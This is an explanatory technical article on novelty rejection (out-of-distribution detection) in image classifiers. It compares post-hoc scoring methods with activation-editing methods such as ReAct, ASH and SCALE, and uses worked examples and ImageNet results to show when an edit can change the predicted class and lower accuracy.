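# Post-hoc and Architectural Novelty Rejection: Why Changing a Network's Internals Can Cost Classification Accuracy

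## What is novelty rejection, and which parts of a network can a detector change?

Novelty rejection is a classifier's ability to withhold a label from an input that belongs to none of its classes. Ordinary classifiers lack this ability. If a network trained to sort photographs into cats, dogs and horses is given a photograph of a car, it still labels it "cat", "dog" or "horse", because its output layer has no other options. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for methods that detect such inputs, also explains the problem with a car and an animal dataset. The mistake can cause harm. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, gives the example of a diagnostic model that misdiagnoses an unknown disease.

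An input is known if it belongs to one of the trained classes and novel if it belongs to none of them. Researchers call these in-distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. The distinction depends on the class rather than the picture's appearance. A blurry dog is still a dog, and Zhang and colleagues count it as known. Some novel inputs are much harder to detect than others. For the animal network, a wolf would be near novelty because it closely resembles a known class, while the car is far novelty.

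A detector is an extra calculation that flags novel inputs. Some detectors leave the classifier unchanged, while others alter it and may make it worse at its original task, such as telling cats from dogs. Whether a detector alters the classifier depends on where in the network it intervenes, so the parts of the network need names.

### From picture to label to rejection

The hidden layers of a network turn the input into a list of numbers, or activations, called the penultimate features *a*. The final linear layer multiplies *a* by a weight matrix *W* and adds a vector *b* to produce one number per class. These numbers are the logits, *z = Wa + b*, and the predicted class is the one with the largest logit. The softmax function then converts the logits into positive numbers that sum to 1 by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials over all classes. Softmax keeps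 the order of the logits, so it never changes the predicted class.

Suppose a photograph of a dog produces the logits 2 for cat, 5 for dog and 1 for horse. Softmax gives "dog" a probability of 94%. The car might produce the logits 1, 2 and 0.5, so "dog" again has the highest probability, at 63%.

The detector computes a score for each input and compares it with a fixed threshold. If the score reaches the threshold, the system outputs the predicted class; if not, it rejects the input. With the largest softmax probability as the score and a threshold of 80%, the system accepts the dog and rejects the car. Some papers flip the sign, so that a high score means novelty. van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues (2026), in *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition*, write the result as a pair, a class and a score. Treating the two separately is useful because a method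 can improve the score while making the class predictions less accurate.

### Measuring a detector

The most common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) interprets it as the probability that a random known input scores higher than a random novel one, when known inputs are the positive class. If four known pictures score 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60, and two novel ones score 0.85 and 0.50, the known picture scores higher in six of the eight known-novel pairs, so the AUROC is 75%. Random scores would give 50% and perfect separation 100%.

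FPR95 measures a detector's performance at a single threshold instead of all of them. The tester sets the threshold to accept 95% of known inputs, then measures the share of novel inputs it also accepts, so lower is better. If the threshold accepts 950 of 1,000 known pictures and 120 of 400 novel ones, FPR95 is 30%. Zhang and colleagues treat novel inputs as the positive class, so their FPR95 is the share of known inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of novel ones. Two tables that both report FPR95 may therefore not be comparable.

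The two measures can give very different impressions of the same detector. *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues, 2022) lists results for the largest-softmax score on a standard network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Averaged over four sets of novel images, the AUROC is 82%, which sounds respectable, but the FPR95 is 67%. This means that when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar images, the detector also accepts about two-thirds of the novel ones.

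Neither number depends on whether the known inputs get the right label. Classification accuracy measures this as the share of known test inputs given the right class, before the system rejects anything. Van den Bergh and colleagues also use the correct classification rate, which counts only known inputs that the system both accepts and labels correctly. Suppose a network labels 90 of 100 known pictures correctly, and the threshold then rejects five of the 100, three of them correctly labelled. Accuracy is 90% and the correct classification rate is 87%.

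Almost any useful threshold rejects some correct answers, even when the network is unchanged, but an operator can recover them by loosening the threshold. No threshold can reverse a fall in classification accuracy, because the network is assigning more wrong labels.

### Three names for nearly the same task

Papers on this problem use the terms novelty detection, open-set recognition and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, distinguish the three by what the system has to do. In novelty detection, the system only has to decide whether an input is novel. In open-set recognition, and in OOD detection when applied to a classifier, it also has to sort the known inputs into classes.

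Open-set recognition and OOD detection differ mostly in how researchers test them. Open-set researchers usually split one dataset by class, for example by training on six of the ten handwritten digits and using the other four as novel inputs. OOD researchers usually train on a whole dataset and draw their novel inputs from other datasets. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, ran methods from both traditions on both kinds of test and found that a method that did well on one kind was likely to do well on the other. "Novelty rejection" here means the double task, whichever tradition a method comes from. It excludes selective classification, which withholds doubtful labels on inputs from the known classes.

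### Where the methods came from

One of the earliest methods for deep networks was OpenMax, which Bendale and Boult (2015) presented in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*. They attributed much of the difficulty of rejecting unknown images to softmax, whose probabilities must sum to 1 over the known classes and so leave no room for "none of these". OpenMax replaces softmax on a finished network, without retraining. For each class, Bendale and Boult averaged the logit vectors of the training images that the network had classified correctly. (They call the logit layer "penultimate".) They then fitted a Weibull distribution, a curve suited to extreme values, to the 20 largest distances from that average. For a new image, OpenMax uses the fitted curves to estimate how far the image lies from its ten top-ranked classes, reduces those logits accordingly, and gives the total amount removed to an extra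 "unknown" class. If "unknown" wins, or the winner's probability is too low, the system rejects the image. On 80,000 test images, including 15,000 from unseen categories and 15,000 made to fool networks, OpenMax handled 3,450 more correctly than softmax with the best threshold. But OpenMax can also change the label of an image it accepts. Suppose an odd picture of a dog has logits of 5 for dog and 4 for cat, and OpenMax removes 60% of the first and 10% of the second. Dog falls to 2, cat falls to 3.6, and "unknown" receives 3.4, so the system labels the image "cat".

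Hendrycks and Gimpel used a much simpler score, the largest softmax probability, which became the baseline for later work. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection". A digit classifier fed random noise gave its predicted class an average probability of 91%, so the score is misleading as a measure of confidence. It was still useful for detecting noise, with an AUROC of 90%, because real digits mostly scored higher. The score did far worse when novel inputs resembled the training data. For a grammatical tagger trained on newswire and tested on weblogs, AUROC was only 61%. *Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Effective on Large-Scale Datasets?* (Roady, Hayes and colleagues, 2019) sorts detection methods into two families. Inference methods change how the system uses a trained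 network's outputs. Feature-space regularisation changes the network or its training to move known and novel inputs further apart in feature space.

### Four levels of intervention

That division is still used, but it is too coarse for a question about classification accuracy because each family contains two kinds of method that treat the classifier differently.

| Level | What the method changes | Do the stored weights change? | Can the predicted class change? |
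|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring method | Nothing in the network's own calculation | No | No |
| Activation-editing method | Activations, or a temporary mask on weights, at inference | No | Yes, if the edited calculation also supplies the label |
| Training-time method | The loss, an auxiliary task or the training data | Yes | Yes |
| Architectural change | The layers or the output head | Yes, in nearly all cases | Yes |

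A scoring method computes a novelty score from features or logits that the network already produces. The label still comes from the original logits, so classification accuracy stays exactly the same. OpenMax was the only exception among the five add-ons that van den Bergh and colleagues compared, because it changes the logits before it picks the class. In the table it belongs closer to the editing methods, although it works on logits rather than activations.

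If a network maps a known and a novel input to nearly the same features, a detector that scores those features cannot separate them, whatever formula it uses. This is the main argument for changing the network's internals. However, Yang and colleagues note that retraining can be prohibitively expensive for a system in production.

An activation-editing method changes the features before they reach the final layer. *ReAct* (2021), for example, caps each activation at a threshold, such as the value that 90% of activations on known inputs stay below. This changes the logits but not the stored weights, and because a cap can lower one logit more than another, the predicted class may change. A system can avoid this by running the final layer twice, once on the original features for the label and once on the edited features for the novelty score.

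Training-time methods produce a new classifier. Some need nothing beyond the usual training images. One of these, LogitNorm, holds the length of the logit vector constant during training, to curb overconfidence. Others bring in examples of novelty. Outlier Exposure adds a second term to the ordinary loss, so that for a known image *x* with label *y* and an outlier image *x′* the network minimises

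*L(f(x), y) + λ · L_OE(U, f(x′))*.

Here *f* is the network, *U* is the uniform distribution over the known classes, and *L_OE* is a penalty that grows as the prediction on the outlier departs from uniform. *λ* sets how much this penalty counts relative to ordinary classification. Once training changes the weights, any input from a known class may receive a different label. Accuracy may fall or rise, and finding out which requires testing the network again.

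In the narrow sense, architectural changes alter a network's layers or output head. Roady and colleagues describe two common ones: adding a "background" output trained on images from outside the known classes, and replacing softmax with a separate yes-or-no output for each class. A network with a background output can misclassify an image from a known class, such as a cat, as background before any threshold is applied. Nearly all such changes require retraining, so in practice they overlap with training-time methods. Writers also use "architectural" more broadly for any change to activations, losses or the geometry of the feature space.

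Researchers use the term "post-hoc" for any method that needs no retraining, which obscures the most important distinction, between scoring and activation editing. Lu and colleagues define post-hoc methods as those that modify none of the model's parameters, and they include *ReAct*. In *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Guglielmo and Masana (2026) distinguish "scoring" from "score-enhancing" methods, but they call both post-hoc.

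A post-hoc method leaves the stored weights unchanged, but it can still change the predictions if the system chooses the class from the edited logits. Djurisic and colleagues found that *ReAct* lowered ImageNet accuracy from 76.13% to 73.75% when the edited calculation also supplied the label. Lu and colleagues write that reshaping features leaves the original classification results unchanged. Both statements can be true, because a system can use the same method and still take the label from the original logits.

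## How does a detector work when it only reads a trained network?

Scoring methods differ mainly in which of a trained network's features and logits they use, and that affects which novel inputs they can catch.

To see the difference, suppose the cat, dog and horse network has only four penultimate features. Its logits for cat, dog and horse are the first three features, and the final layer gives the fourth zero weight. The network labels three photographs "dog": a dog with features (2, 5, 1, 0.2), a car with features (1, 2, 0.5, 0.2) and a wolf with features (2, 5, 1, 1). The wolf differs from the dog only in the fourth feature, so the two have the same logits.

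### Scores from the logits

The largest softmax probability is again 94% for the dog and 63% for the car, and the wolf also gets 94%. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so their overall level doesn't affect it. Logits of −1, 2 and −2 would also give 94%, although each is three lower than the dog's corresponding logit.

The largest logit keeps that level. It is 5 for the dog and the wolf and 2 for the car. *The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) found that the largest logit detects novelty slightly better than the largest softmax probability on all five of its tests, though the softmax probability does better on some larger networks.

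The energy score uses all the logits:

*log(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K))*,

where *K* is the number of classes. (Strictly, the energy is the negative of this number.) It gives 5.07 for the dog and the wolf and 2.46 for the car. The result is never below the largest logit and never exceeds it by more than log *K*, which is 1.10 for three classes. When one class dominates, the two scores are almost the same.

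No score of this kind can separate the wolf from the dog, because their logits are identical.

### Scores from the features

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's features lie from the nearest class, allowing for how much features normally vary. The developer averages the training features of each class *k* to get a mean *μ_k*, and computes one covariance matrix *Σ* for all classes, which records how the features vary separately and together. The score is the smallest value, over all classes, of

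*(a − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ_k)*.

Suppose the average dog has features (1, 5, 1, 0), and the features vary independently, with a standard deviation of 1 for the first three and 0.5 for the fourth. The dog in the photograph is one standard deviation from the average on the first feature and 0.4 on the fourth, so its score is 1² + 0.4² = 1.16. The wolf is two standard deviations away on the fourth feature and one on another, so its score is 1² + 2² = 5. The car scores 9.41, mostly because its second feature is so low.

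A nearest-neighbour score is the distance from the new input's features to those of the *k*-th closest training image. It requires storing the training images' features, but no assumption about the shape of the classes. If *k* is 1 and the training image closest to all three photographs is a dog with features (1.5, 5, 1, 0.1), the distances are 0.51 for the photograph of the dog, 1.03 for the wolf and 3.08 for the car.

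*ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) combines features with logits, because some novel inputs stand out in only one of them. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Mueller and Hein, 2023) gives the full calculation. ViM first finds the directions in which the training features vary most, called the principal space. The residual is the length of the part of a new input's features that lies outside this space. ViM multiplies the residual by a constant *α* to get a "virtual logit". This constant is the average largest logit on the training images divided by their average residual, so the virtual logit has the scale of a real one. ViM then appends the virtual logit to the real logits and applies softmax. The probability of the virtual class is the novelty score.

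In the example, the principal space covers the first three features and the residual is the size of the fourth. If the training images have an average largest logit of 5 and an average residual of 0.4, *α* is 12.5. The virtual logit is then 2.5 for the dog and the car and 12.5 for the wolf. The car and the wolf both get high scores, the car because its real logits are low and the wolf because its residual is large.

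| Score | Dog | Car | Wolf | What it needs from the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability (low means novel) | 94% | 63% | 94% | Nothing |
| Largest logit (low means novel) | 5 | 2 | 5 | Nothing |
| Energy score (low means novel) | 5.07 | 2.46 | 5.07 | Nothing |
| Mahalanobis distance (high means novel) | 1.16 | 9.41 | 5.00 | Class means and one covariance matrix |
| Nearest-neighbour distance (high means novel) | 0.51 | 3.08 | 1.03 | The stored features of training images |
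| ViM (high means novel) | 7% | 51% | 99.9% | The principal space and *α* |

Every method also needs some known images to set the threshold. The example favors the feature scores because it assumes that the network has a feature that differs between wolves and dogs, which a real network may not have.

### Why classification accuracy stays the same

The score is a separate function of *a* and *z*, computed after the network has finished. Computing it doesn't change *W*, *b* or any earlier layer, so every known image keeps its label and classification accuracy cannot change. This holds even for ViM, which adds a virtual logit to the real ones, because the real logits keep their order and the virtual one is used only to decide whether to reject an image.

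The one condition is that the score must not choose the class. A system that computes each class's Mahalanobis distance and outputs the nearest class, instead of the one with the largest logit, is a different classifier, and its accuracy has to be measured again.

The choice of score still affects how many correct answers the system rejects as the threshold tightens.

### GHOST: a Gaussian for every feature of every class

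Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *GHOST*, started from the idea that each feature follows a roughly Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution within a class. Their method runs the training images through the finished network, keeps those that the network classifies correctly, and records the mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* of each feature for each class. For a new image, GHOST takes the predicted class and adds up how many standard deviations each feature lies from that class's mean:

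*s = Σ_d |a_d − μ_d| / σ_d*.

The final score is the largest logit divided by *s*. With the same means and standard deviations as before, *s* is 1.4 for the dog, 3.0 for the wolf and 3.9 for the car. The scores are 5/1.4 = 3.6, 5/3.0 = 1.7 and 2/3.9 = 0.5. A novel image can therefore have a large logit and still get a low score if its features are unusual for the predicted class. GHOST gives each class its own spread, unlike the Mahalanobis distance, but it ignores correlations between features.

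Rabinowitz and colleagues tested it mainly on two large networks that others had trained on ImageNet. MAE-H is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, and ConvNeXtV2-H is a convolutional network. The novel images came from four collections. NINCO contains only images that its makers checked to make sure they showed no ImageNet objects, and OpenImage-O comes from a public image database. 21K-P Easy and 21K-P Hard use classes from a larger version of ImageNet. The Easy classes are far from the known ones, and the Hard classes are close to them. The results on MAE-H were as follows, with AUROC first and FPR95 second.

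| Novel images | GHOST | Largest softmax probability | Largest logit | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NINCO | 91% / 47% | 83% / 65% | 79% / 62% | 84% / 64% |
| OpenImage-O | 95% / 26% | 87% / 52% | 82% / 49% | 94% / 30% |
| 21K-P Easy | 84% / 58% | 80% / 65% | 75% / 63% | 86% / 52% |
| 21K-P Hard | 81% / 62% | 75% / 75% | 71% / 74% | 70% / 80% |

GHOST has a clear advantage on NINCO and 21K-P Hard, but the nearest-neighbour score beats it on 21K-P Easy. Even at its best, GHOST accepts about a quarter of the novel images when the threshold is set to accept 95% of known ones.

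Rabinowitz and colleagues also set the threshold to keep 95% of the network's correct answers, which is closer to what an operator cares about. At that threshold, GHOST accepted 35% of the NINCO images, compared with 51% for both the softmax and the largest-logit scores. GHOST also spread its wrongful rejections more evenly across the classes. At a threshold that accepted 10% of NINCO images, the standard deviation of its correct classification rate across classes was 21% of the mean, compared with 45% for softmax.

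The Gaussian assumption holds only roughly. A normality test rejected it for 2.79% of the 1.28 million feature distributions in MAE-H, or about 36,000. Rabinowitz and colleagues say this rate is expected by chance, but they had corrected for multiple testing, which should make even one false rejection unlikely. The rejections therefore suggest that many features are not Gaussian. The method can still work because it uses only means and standard deviations.

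They recommend running the test before applying GHOST to a new network, and point to DenseNet-121, an older network with an 8.27% rejection rate, where GHOST often did no better than the simple scores. But the test is a poor guide to how much GHOST will help. Swin-T, a smaller transformer, had the lowest rejection rate, 0.56%, yet GHOST's lead over softmax on NINCO was only three AUROC points there, compared with eight on MAE-H.

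### Detectors built on neural collapse

GHOST works with whatever spread each class has, while other detectors build on a pattern called neural collapse. Late in training, the features of each class shrink towards a single point, and the class points spread out at equal distances and equal angles. Each class's row of weights in *W* also comes to point in the same direction as that class's features, once the overall feature mean is subtracted.

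Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2023), in *NECO*, observed that the average feature vector of novel images becomes nearly perpendicular to the class means as training goes on. Their score is the share of a feature vector's length that lies in the principal space of the known data:

*NECO(a) = ‖Pa‖ / ‖a‖*,

where *P* projects onto that space. Known inputs should keep most of their length and novel ones should lose it. For vision transformers they also multiply the result by the largest logit. On an ImageNet transformer, averaged over five sets of novel images, NECO had an FPR95 of 27.5%, against 29.5% for ViM and 33.1% for the largest logit alone.

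Ben Ammar and colleagues prove that, under ideal collapse, the score separates known inputs from the *average* of the novel features. An individual novel image can lie far from that average, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the detector will reject it. They also report weaker results on DeiT, a transformer that learns partly by imitating another network.

Liu and Qin (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, made more use of the final layer. Their detector, NCI, computes

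*cos(w_c, a − μ_G) · ‖w_c‖ + α‖a‖₁*,

where *w_c* is the weight vector of the predicted class, *μ_G* is the mean of all training features, and *‖a‖₁* is the sum of the absolute activations. The cosine measures whether the features point towards the predicted class. The second term reflects an expectation that known features lie further from zero than novel ones, and the constant *α* sets how much it counts. Apart from *μ_G*, NCI needs nothing from the training data. It does need a value for *α*, which Liu and Qin chose using images of random noise.

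NCI was designed to work across datasets, since existing scores often did well on one and poorly on another. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the nearest-neighbour score had an average AUROC of 92.2% and NCI 90.5%. On ImageNet, the nearest-neighbour score had 82.6% and NCI 88.6%. NCI's second term made no difference on CIFAR-10 but added about four points on ImageNet, where the classes form looser clusters. This suggests that clustering scores work less well when a network is far from collapse.

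### Does a classifier keep the evidence of novelty?

All these scores rely on features that the network learned for classification. Training favours features that help separate cats from dogs and horses, and a feature for wheels doesn't help with that. According to *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023), feature-based detectors fail when the network never learned to represent the novel part of the image.

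Dietterich and Guyer's familiarity hypothesis holds that logit-based detectors work mainly by detecting that familiar features are missing. On this view, the car gets a low score because it has no fur or muzzle, and its wheels have little effect on the score.

Their first evidence comes from a network trained on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, in which an image from a known class had about ten activations above 1 and an image from a novel class had about six. To see which features were missing, they trained another network on eight kinds of object, including dogs, boats and trains, and blurred the object in each known photograph to find the features that responded to it. For the novel image with the lowest score, they traced 7.5 points of the shortfall in its largest logit to such features, and 6.2 of those points came from weak activation of features that normally count in favour of the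 class. The same kind of feature accounted for nearly all the variation across the 857 novel images.

This is good evidence about logits, though part of it follows from the definition of a logit. A logit is a weighted sum of features, so a low one must come from weak positive contributions or strong negative ones. The experiment shows that low logits come mostly from weak positive contributions, but it doesn't rule out other signs of novelty in the features.

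The Mahalanobis distance offers a more direct check, because it responds to unusual values in any feature. Dietterich and Guyer predicted that it would do worse than the largest logit, and it did. Its AUROC was 60% against 88% on CIFAR-10, and 63% against 82% on the easier of two ImageNet tests. But it does not always do worse. When Ben Ammar and colleagues tested a vision transformer, both scores reached 93% on ImageNet. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes and CIFAR-10 as the novel ones, Mahalanobis reached 95% and the largest logit 93%. That transformer had first trained on a much larger image collection, so it may have had features for many of the "novel" objects.

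If the hypothesis is right, a known object that is partly hidden should look novel, and when Dietterich and Guyer blurred the known objects, AUROC fell from 67% to 54%. They also expect a photograph of both a dog and an unfamiliar machine to pass as known, because the dog alone produces a high logit. Near novelty is even harder to detect. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses "familiarity trap" for novel classes so similar to known ones that the network confidently confuses the two, as it does with the wolf.

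### COSTARR and the attenuation hypothesis

Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *COSTARR*, agree that logit-based detectors measure familiarity, but they trace the problem to the final layer. This layer computes each logit by multiplying each feature by a class-specific weight and adding up the products. Many of the weights are close to zero, because a feature that helps to identify horses should usually not affect the logit for cats. These small weights are good for classification, but they also shrink, or attenuate, unusual activations that could have exposed a novel input. According to their attenuation hypothesis, a detector should use the features both before and after the weights are applied.

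COSTARR does this in four steps:

1. It takes the predicted class *j* and multiplies each feature by the matching weight, which gives a second list *h*, with entries *a_d · w_{j,d}*.
2. It joins *a* and *h* into one long vector *c*.
3. It computes the cosine similarity between *c* and *m_j*, the average of such vectors over correctly classified training images of class *j*, and rescales it to lie between 0 and 1.
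4. It multiplies the result by *λ*, the largest logit rescaled to the same range.

The score is *λ · ½(1 + cos(c, m_j))*, where *m_j* is the average vector the method stores for class *j*, and a low value means novelty. For one ImageNet class, known images had an average logit of 8.96, and the NINCO images most confidently assigned to it averaged 8.14, so the two groups are hard to tell apart by logit. Their average COSTARR scores were 0.65 and 0.37, respectively.

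In their main experiment, Rabinowitz and colleagues compared COSTARR with other methods on five networks trained on ImageNet and four sets of novel images. They set each threshold beforehand, using 10,000 known and 10,000 novel images, and then measured the share of images in a fresh mixture that the system handled correctly, by labelling known images accurately and rejecting novel ones. COSTARR came first in all twenty combinations of network and novel set, though the margins varied. With NINCO as the novel set, it handled 78.8% of images correctly on the transformer Hiera-H, against 75.8% for PostMax, the previous best method. On ConvNeXtV2-H, the figures were 75.6% and 75.5%.

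The hypothesis rests on ablations that removed parts of the score. The metric was the area under the curve of the correct classification rate against the share of novel images accepted. On Hiera-H with NINCO, the full score reached 0.812, the original features alone 0.809 and the weighted features alone 0.807, so either set of features does almost as well as both. On ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, the gap looks much larger, with 0.699 for the full score, 0.681 for the original features and 0.365 for the weighted ones.

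But the reduced versions also chose the class, by picking the one with the highest similarity, whereas full COSTARR takes the label from the logits. Some of that collapse may come from wrong labels rather than poor detection. The ablations support using the original features, but they are weaker evidence that a detector needs both lists.

Rabinowitz and colleagues did not include GHOST in this comparison. However, both papers use the MAE-H network and report the same 83% AUROC for the softmax score on NINCO, so their results there can be roughly compared. GHOST reaches 91% and COSTARR 90%. GHOST uses the weighted features only through the logit, so its result also suggests that the original features matter most.

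The two hypotheses are mostly compatible. The familiarity hypothesis describes what logit-based scores measure, and the attenuation hypothesis offers a reason for it. They differ on whether the penultimate features still contain usable evidence of novelty. The results on large ImageNet networks favour Rabinowitz and colleagues on this point. Mahalanobis may have failed in Dietterich and Guyer's tests partly because its formula applies one covariance matrix to every class. GHOST and COSTARR both compare an input with the typical features of its predicted class.

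The length of the feature vector is a less reliable clue. Dietterich and Guyer cite several networks in which novel images have shorter vectors, as the familiarity hypothesis would suggest, and NCI relies on the same tendency. PostMax divides the largest logit by this length, which helps only if novel images have longer vectors. Rabinowitz and colleagues conclude that the pattern is not consistent, even across the classes of one network.

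However, the attenuation hypothesis concerns only the last layer, and COSTARR cannot recover anything that earlier layers have lost. If those layers had lost the fourth feature in the example, no score could separate the wolf from the dog.

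## Does editing activations at inference change the predicted class?

It can, if the system takes the label from the edited logits, but some edits change far more labels than others.

Most editing methods are designed to improve the energy score. A few unusual activations can give a novel image a high energy score, and editing is meant to remove their influence before the final layer sums the activations.

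### Five ways to edit

*ReAct* is based on the observation that, in ResNet-50 on ImageNet, novel images tend to produce a few very large activations, while known images produce more even ones. It therefore caps activations at a value, *c*. Setting *c* to the 90th percentile of activations on known images, which is 1.00, lowers the average FPR95 over four sets of novel images from 58% to 31%.

Sun and Li (2021), in *DICE*, masked weights instead. They measured each weight's contribution to a class by multiplying it by its feature's activation and averaging over the training images, then kept the weights with the largest contributions and set the rest to zero. A weight that contributes little to a class on known images can still add noise to the logit when a novel image activates its feature, and masking the weight removes that noise. With 70% of the weights masked, FPR95 on the same four sets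 was 35%. Masking a random 70% raised it to 76%, so the gain depends on which weights are masked.

ASH, the method of Djurisic and colleagues, removes small activations. For each image, it sets every activation below a chosen percentile of that image's own activations to zero. The version called ASH-P stops there. ASH-B sets all the remaining activations to one constant, and ASH-S multiplies them by exp(*r*), where

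*r = Q / Q_p*.

*Q* is the sum of all activations, and *Q_p* is the sum of those that remain after pruning. ASH needs no statistics from the training data. With 90% of activations pruned, ASH-S had an FPR95 of 23%.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection Enhancement*, kept the multiplication and dropped the pruning. Their method, SCALE, computes the same *r* but multiplies every activation by exp(*r*). (They also propose a training-time variant, ISH.)

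Ranked Activation Shift (RAS) makes the most drastic change. Guglielmo and Masana sort the activations of each training image by size and average them across images at each rank to get a reference profile *μ*. For a new image, RAS replaces the largest activation with the largest value in the profile, the next largest with the next value, and so on. Every image then has the same set of activation values and differs from the others only in which feature has which value.

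| Method | Edited logits |
|---|---|
| ReAct | *W* · min(*a*, *c*) + *b* |
| DICE | (*M* ⊙ *W*)*a* + *b*, where *M* is 1 for each weight kept and 0 for the rest, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry |
| ASH-S | *W*(exp(*r*) · *a*ₚ) + *b*, where *a*ₚ is *a* after pruning |
| SCALE | *W*(exp(*r*) · *a*) + *b* |
| RAS | *Wã* + *b*, where *ã* has the values of *μ* in the rank order of *a* |

### When an edit flips the class

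A network with three features and two classes is enough to show the problem. Its weights are *w₁* = (1, 0, 0) for class 1 and *w₂* = (0, 1, 1) for class 2, with no bias. Image A has features (5, 1.5, 1.5), so its logits are 5 and 3 and the network predicts class 1. Image B has features (2, 1.5, 1.5), so its logits are 2 and 3 and the network predicts class 2.

| Edit | Logits for A | Class | Logits for B | Class |
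|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 and 3 | 1 | 2 and 3 | 2 |
| ReAct, cap at 2 | 2 and 3 | **2** | 2 and 3 | 2 |
| DICE, dropping the last weight of class 2 | 5 and 1.5 | 1 | 2 and 1.5 | **1** |
| ASH-P, keeping only the largest activation | 5 and 0 | 1 | 2 and 0 | **1** |
| SCALE, with *Q_p* from the largest activation | 24.8 and 14.9 | 1 | 24.4 and 36.5 | 2 |
| RAS, with profile (2.5, 1.5, 1.2) | 2.5 and 2.7 | **2** | 2.5 and 2.7 | 2 |

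Bold marks a changed class. ReAct changes the prediction for image A because class 1 relied on a single large activation, and the cap lowers class 1's score by 3 without affecting class 2's. ASH and DICE change the prediction for image B because class 2 relied on two moderate activations, and each method discards at least one of them. RAS makes the two images' features identical because they have the same rank order, so no profile could give both images their original classes.

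SCALE flips neither. Multiplying every activation by the same positive number multiplies both logits by that number, and the larger one stays larger.

### Does SCALE guarantee the same class?

Xu and colleagues claim that SCALE is guaranteed to leave classification accuracy unchanged, because it multiplies all the features by the same factor. That would be true if the final layer had no bias. But SCALE multiplies *a* and not the bias *b*, so the bias counts for relatively less after the edit.

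Let *s* = exp(*r*) be the factor by which SCALE multiplies the activations *a*, and suppose the network gives class *i* a higher logit than class *j*. Before scaling, the gap between the two logits is *g* + *β* > 0, where *g* = (*w_i* − *w_j*) · *a* comes from the features and *β* = *b_i* − *b_j* comes from the biases. After scaling, the gap is *sg* + *β*.

When no activation is negative, *r* is at least 1, so *s* is at least 2.7. If *g* is positive or zero, the edited gap is still positive and nothing changes. If *g* is negative, class *i* was ahead only because of its bias, and the order reverses when

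*|g| < β < s|g|*.

For example, give class 1 in the small network a bias of 0.5 and take an image with features (2.8, 1.5, 1.5). The logits are 3.3 and 3, so the network chooses class 1, although without the bias class 2's logit would be higher by 0.2. With *Q_p* taken from the largest activation, *r* is 5.8/2.8 = 2.07 and *s* is 7.9. The logits become 22.7 and 23.8, so the network chooses class 2.

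As *s* grows, SCALE's prediction approaches that of the same network with its bias removed. The loss of accuracy therefore depends on how often the bias determines the predicted class. On ResNet-50, Xu and colleagues report 76.18% accuracy both before and after the edit, so the effect was too small to measure. A few predictions may still have changed, because newly wrong and newly right answers cancel out in an accuracy figure. Guaranteeing that the predicted class stays the same would require scaling the logits after the bias is added.

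Djurisic and colleagues make a similar assumption when they write that ASH-P and ASH-S give exactly the same accuracy because scaling doesn't affect the softmax output. Scaling does change the probabilities. For example, logits of 2 and 3 give the second class a probability of 73%, and doubling them raises this to 88%. The order of the classes stays the same if there is no bias, but can change if there is one.

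### How much accuracy do the edits cost?

Accuracy losses on ImageNet are usually small when the developer picks a sensible setting. All figures below are for ResNet-50, with the label taken from the edited logits.

| Source | Edit | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ReAct* | ReAct, 95th percentile | 75.08% | 74.76% | −0.32 |
| *ReAct* | ReAct, 90th percentile | 75.08% | 73.75% | −1.33 |
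| Djurisic and colleagues | ASH-S, 65% pruned | 76.13% | 76.01% | −0.12 |
| Djurisic and colleagues | ASH-S, 90% pruned | 76.13% | 74.98% | −1.15 |
| Djurisic and colleagues | ASH-S, 99% pruned | 76.13% | 64.98% | −11.15 |
| Djurisic and colleagues | ASH-B, 65% pruned | 76.13% | 74.12% | −2.01 |
| Xu and colleagues | ReAct | 76.18% | 75.58% | −0.60 |
| Xu and colleagues | ASH-S, 85% pruned | 76.18% | 75.51% | −0.67 |
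| Xu and colleagues | SCALE | 76.18% | 76.18% | 0 |
| Guglielmo and Masana | RAS | 76.17% | 76.04% | −0.13 |

ReAct lowers classification accuracy by 1.33 points on a like-for-like comparison, not the 2.38 points that Djurisic and colleagues' figures imply. They give a fall from 76.13% to 73.75%, but the lower figure is identical to the one in *ReAct*, where the unedited network scored only 75.08%. *ReAct* resized every image to 224 by 224 pixels, while the usual preparation for this network crops a slightly larger image, which may explain the lower starting point.

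Xu and colleagues report a smaller loss for ReAct, 0.60 points, which is between the losses at the 95th and 90th percentiles. A slightly higher cap would explain it.

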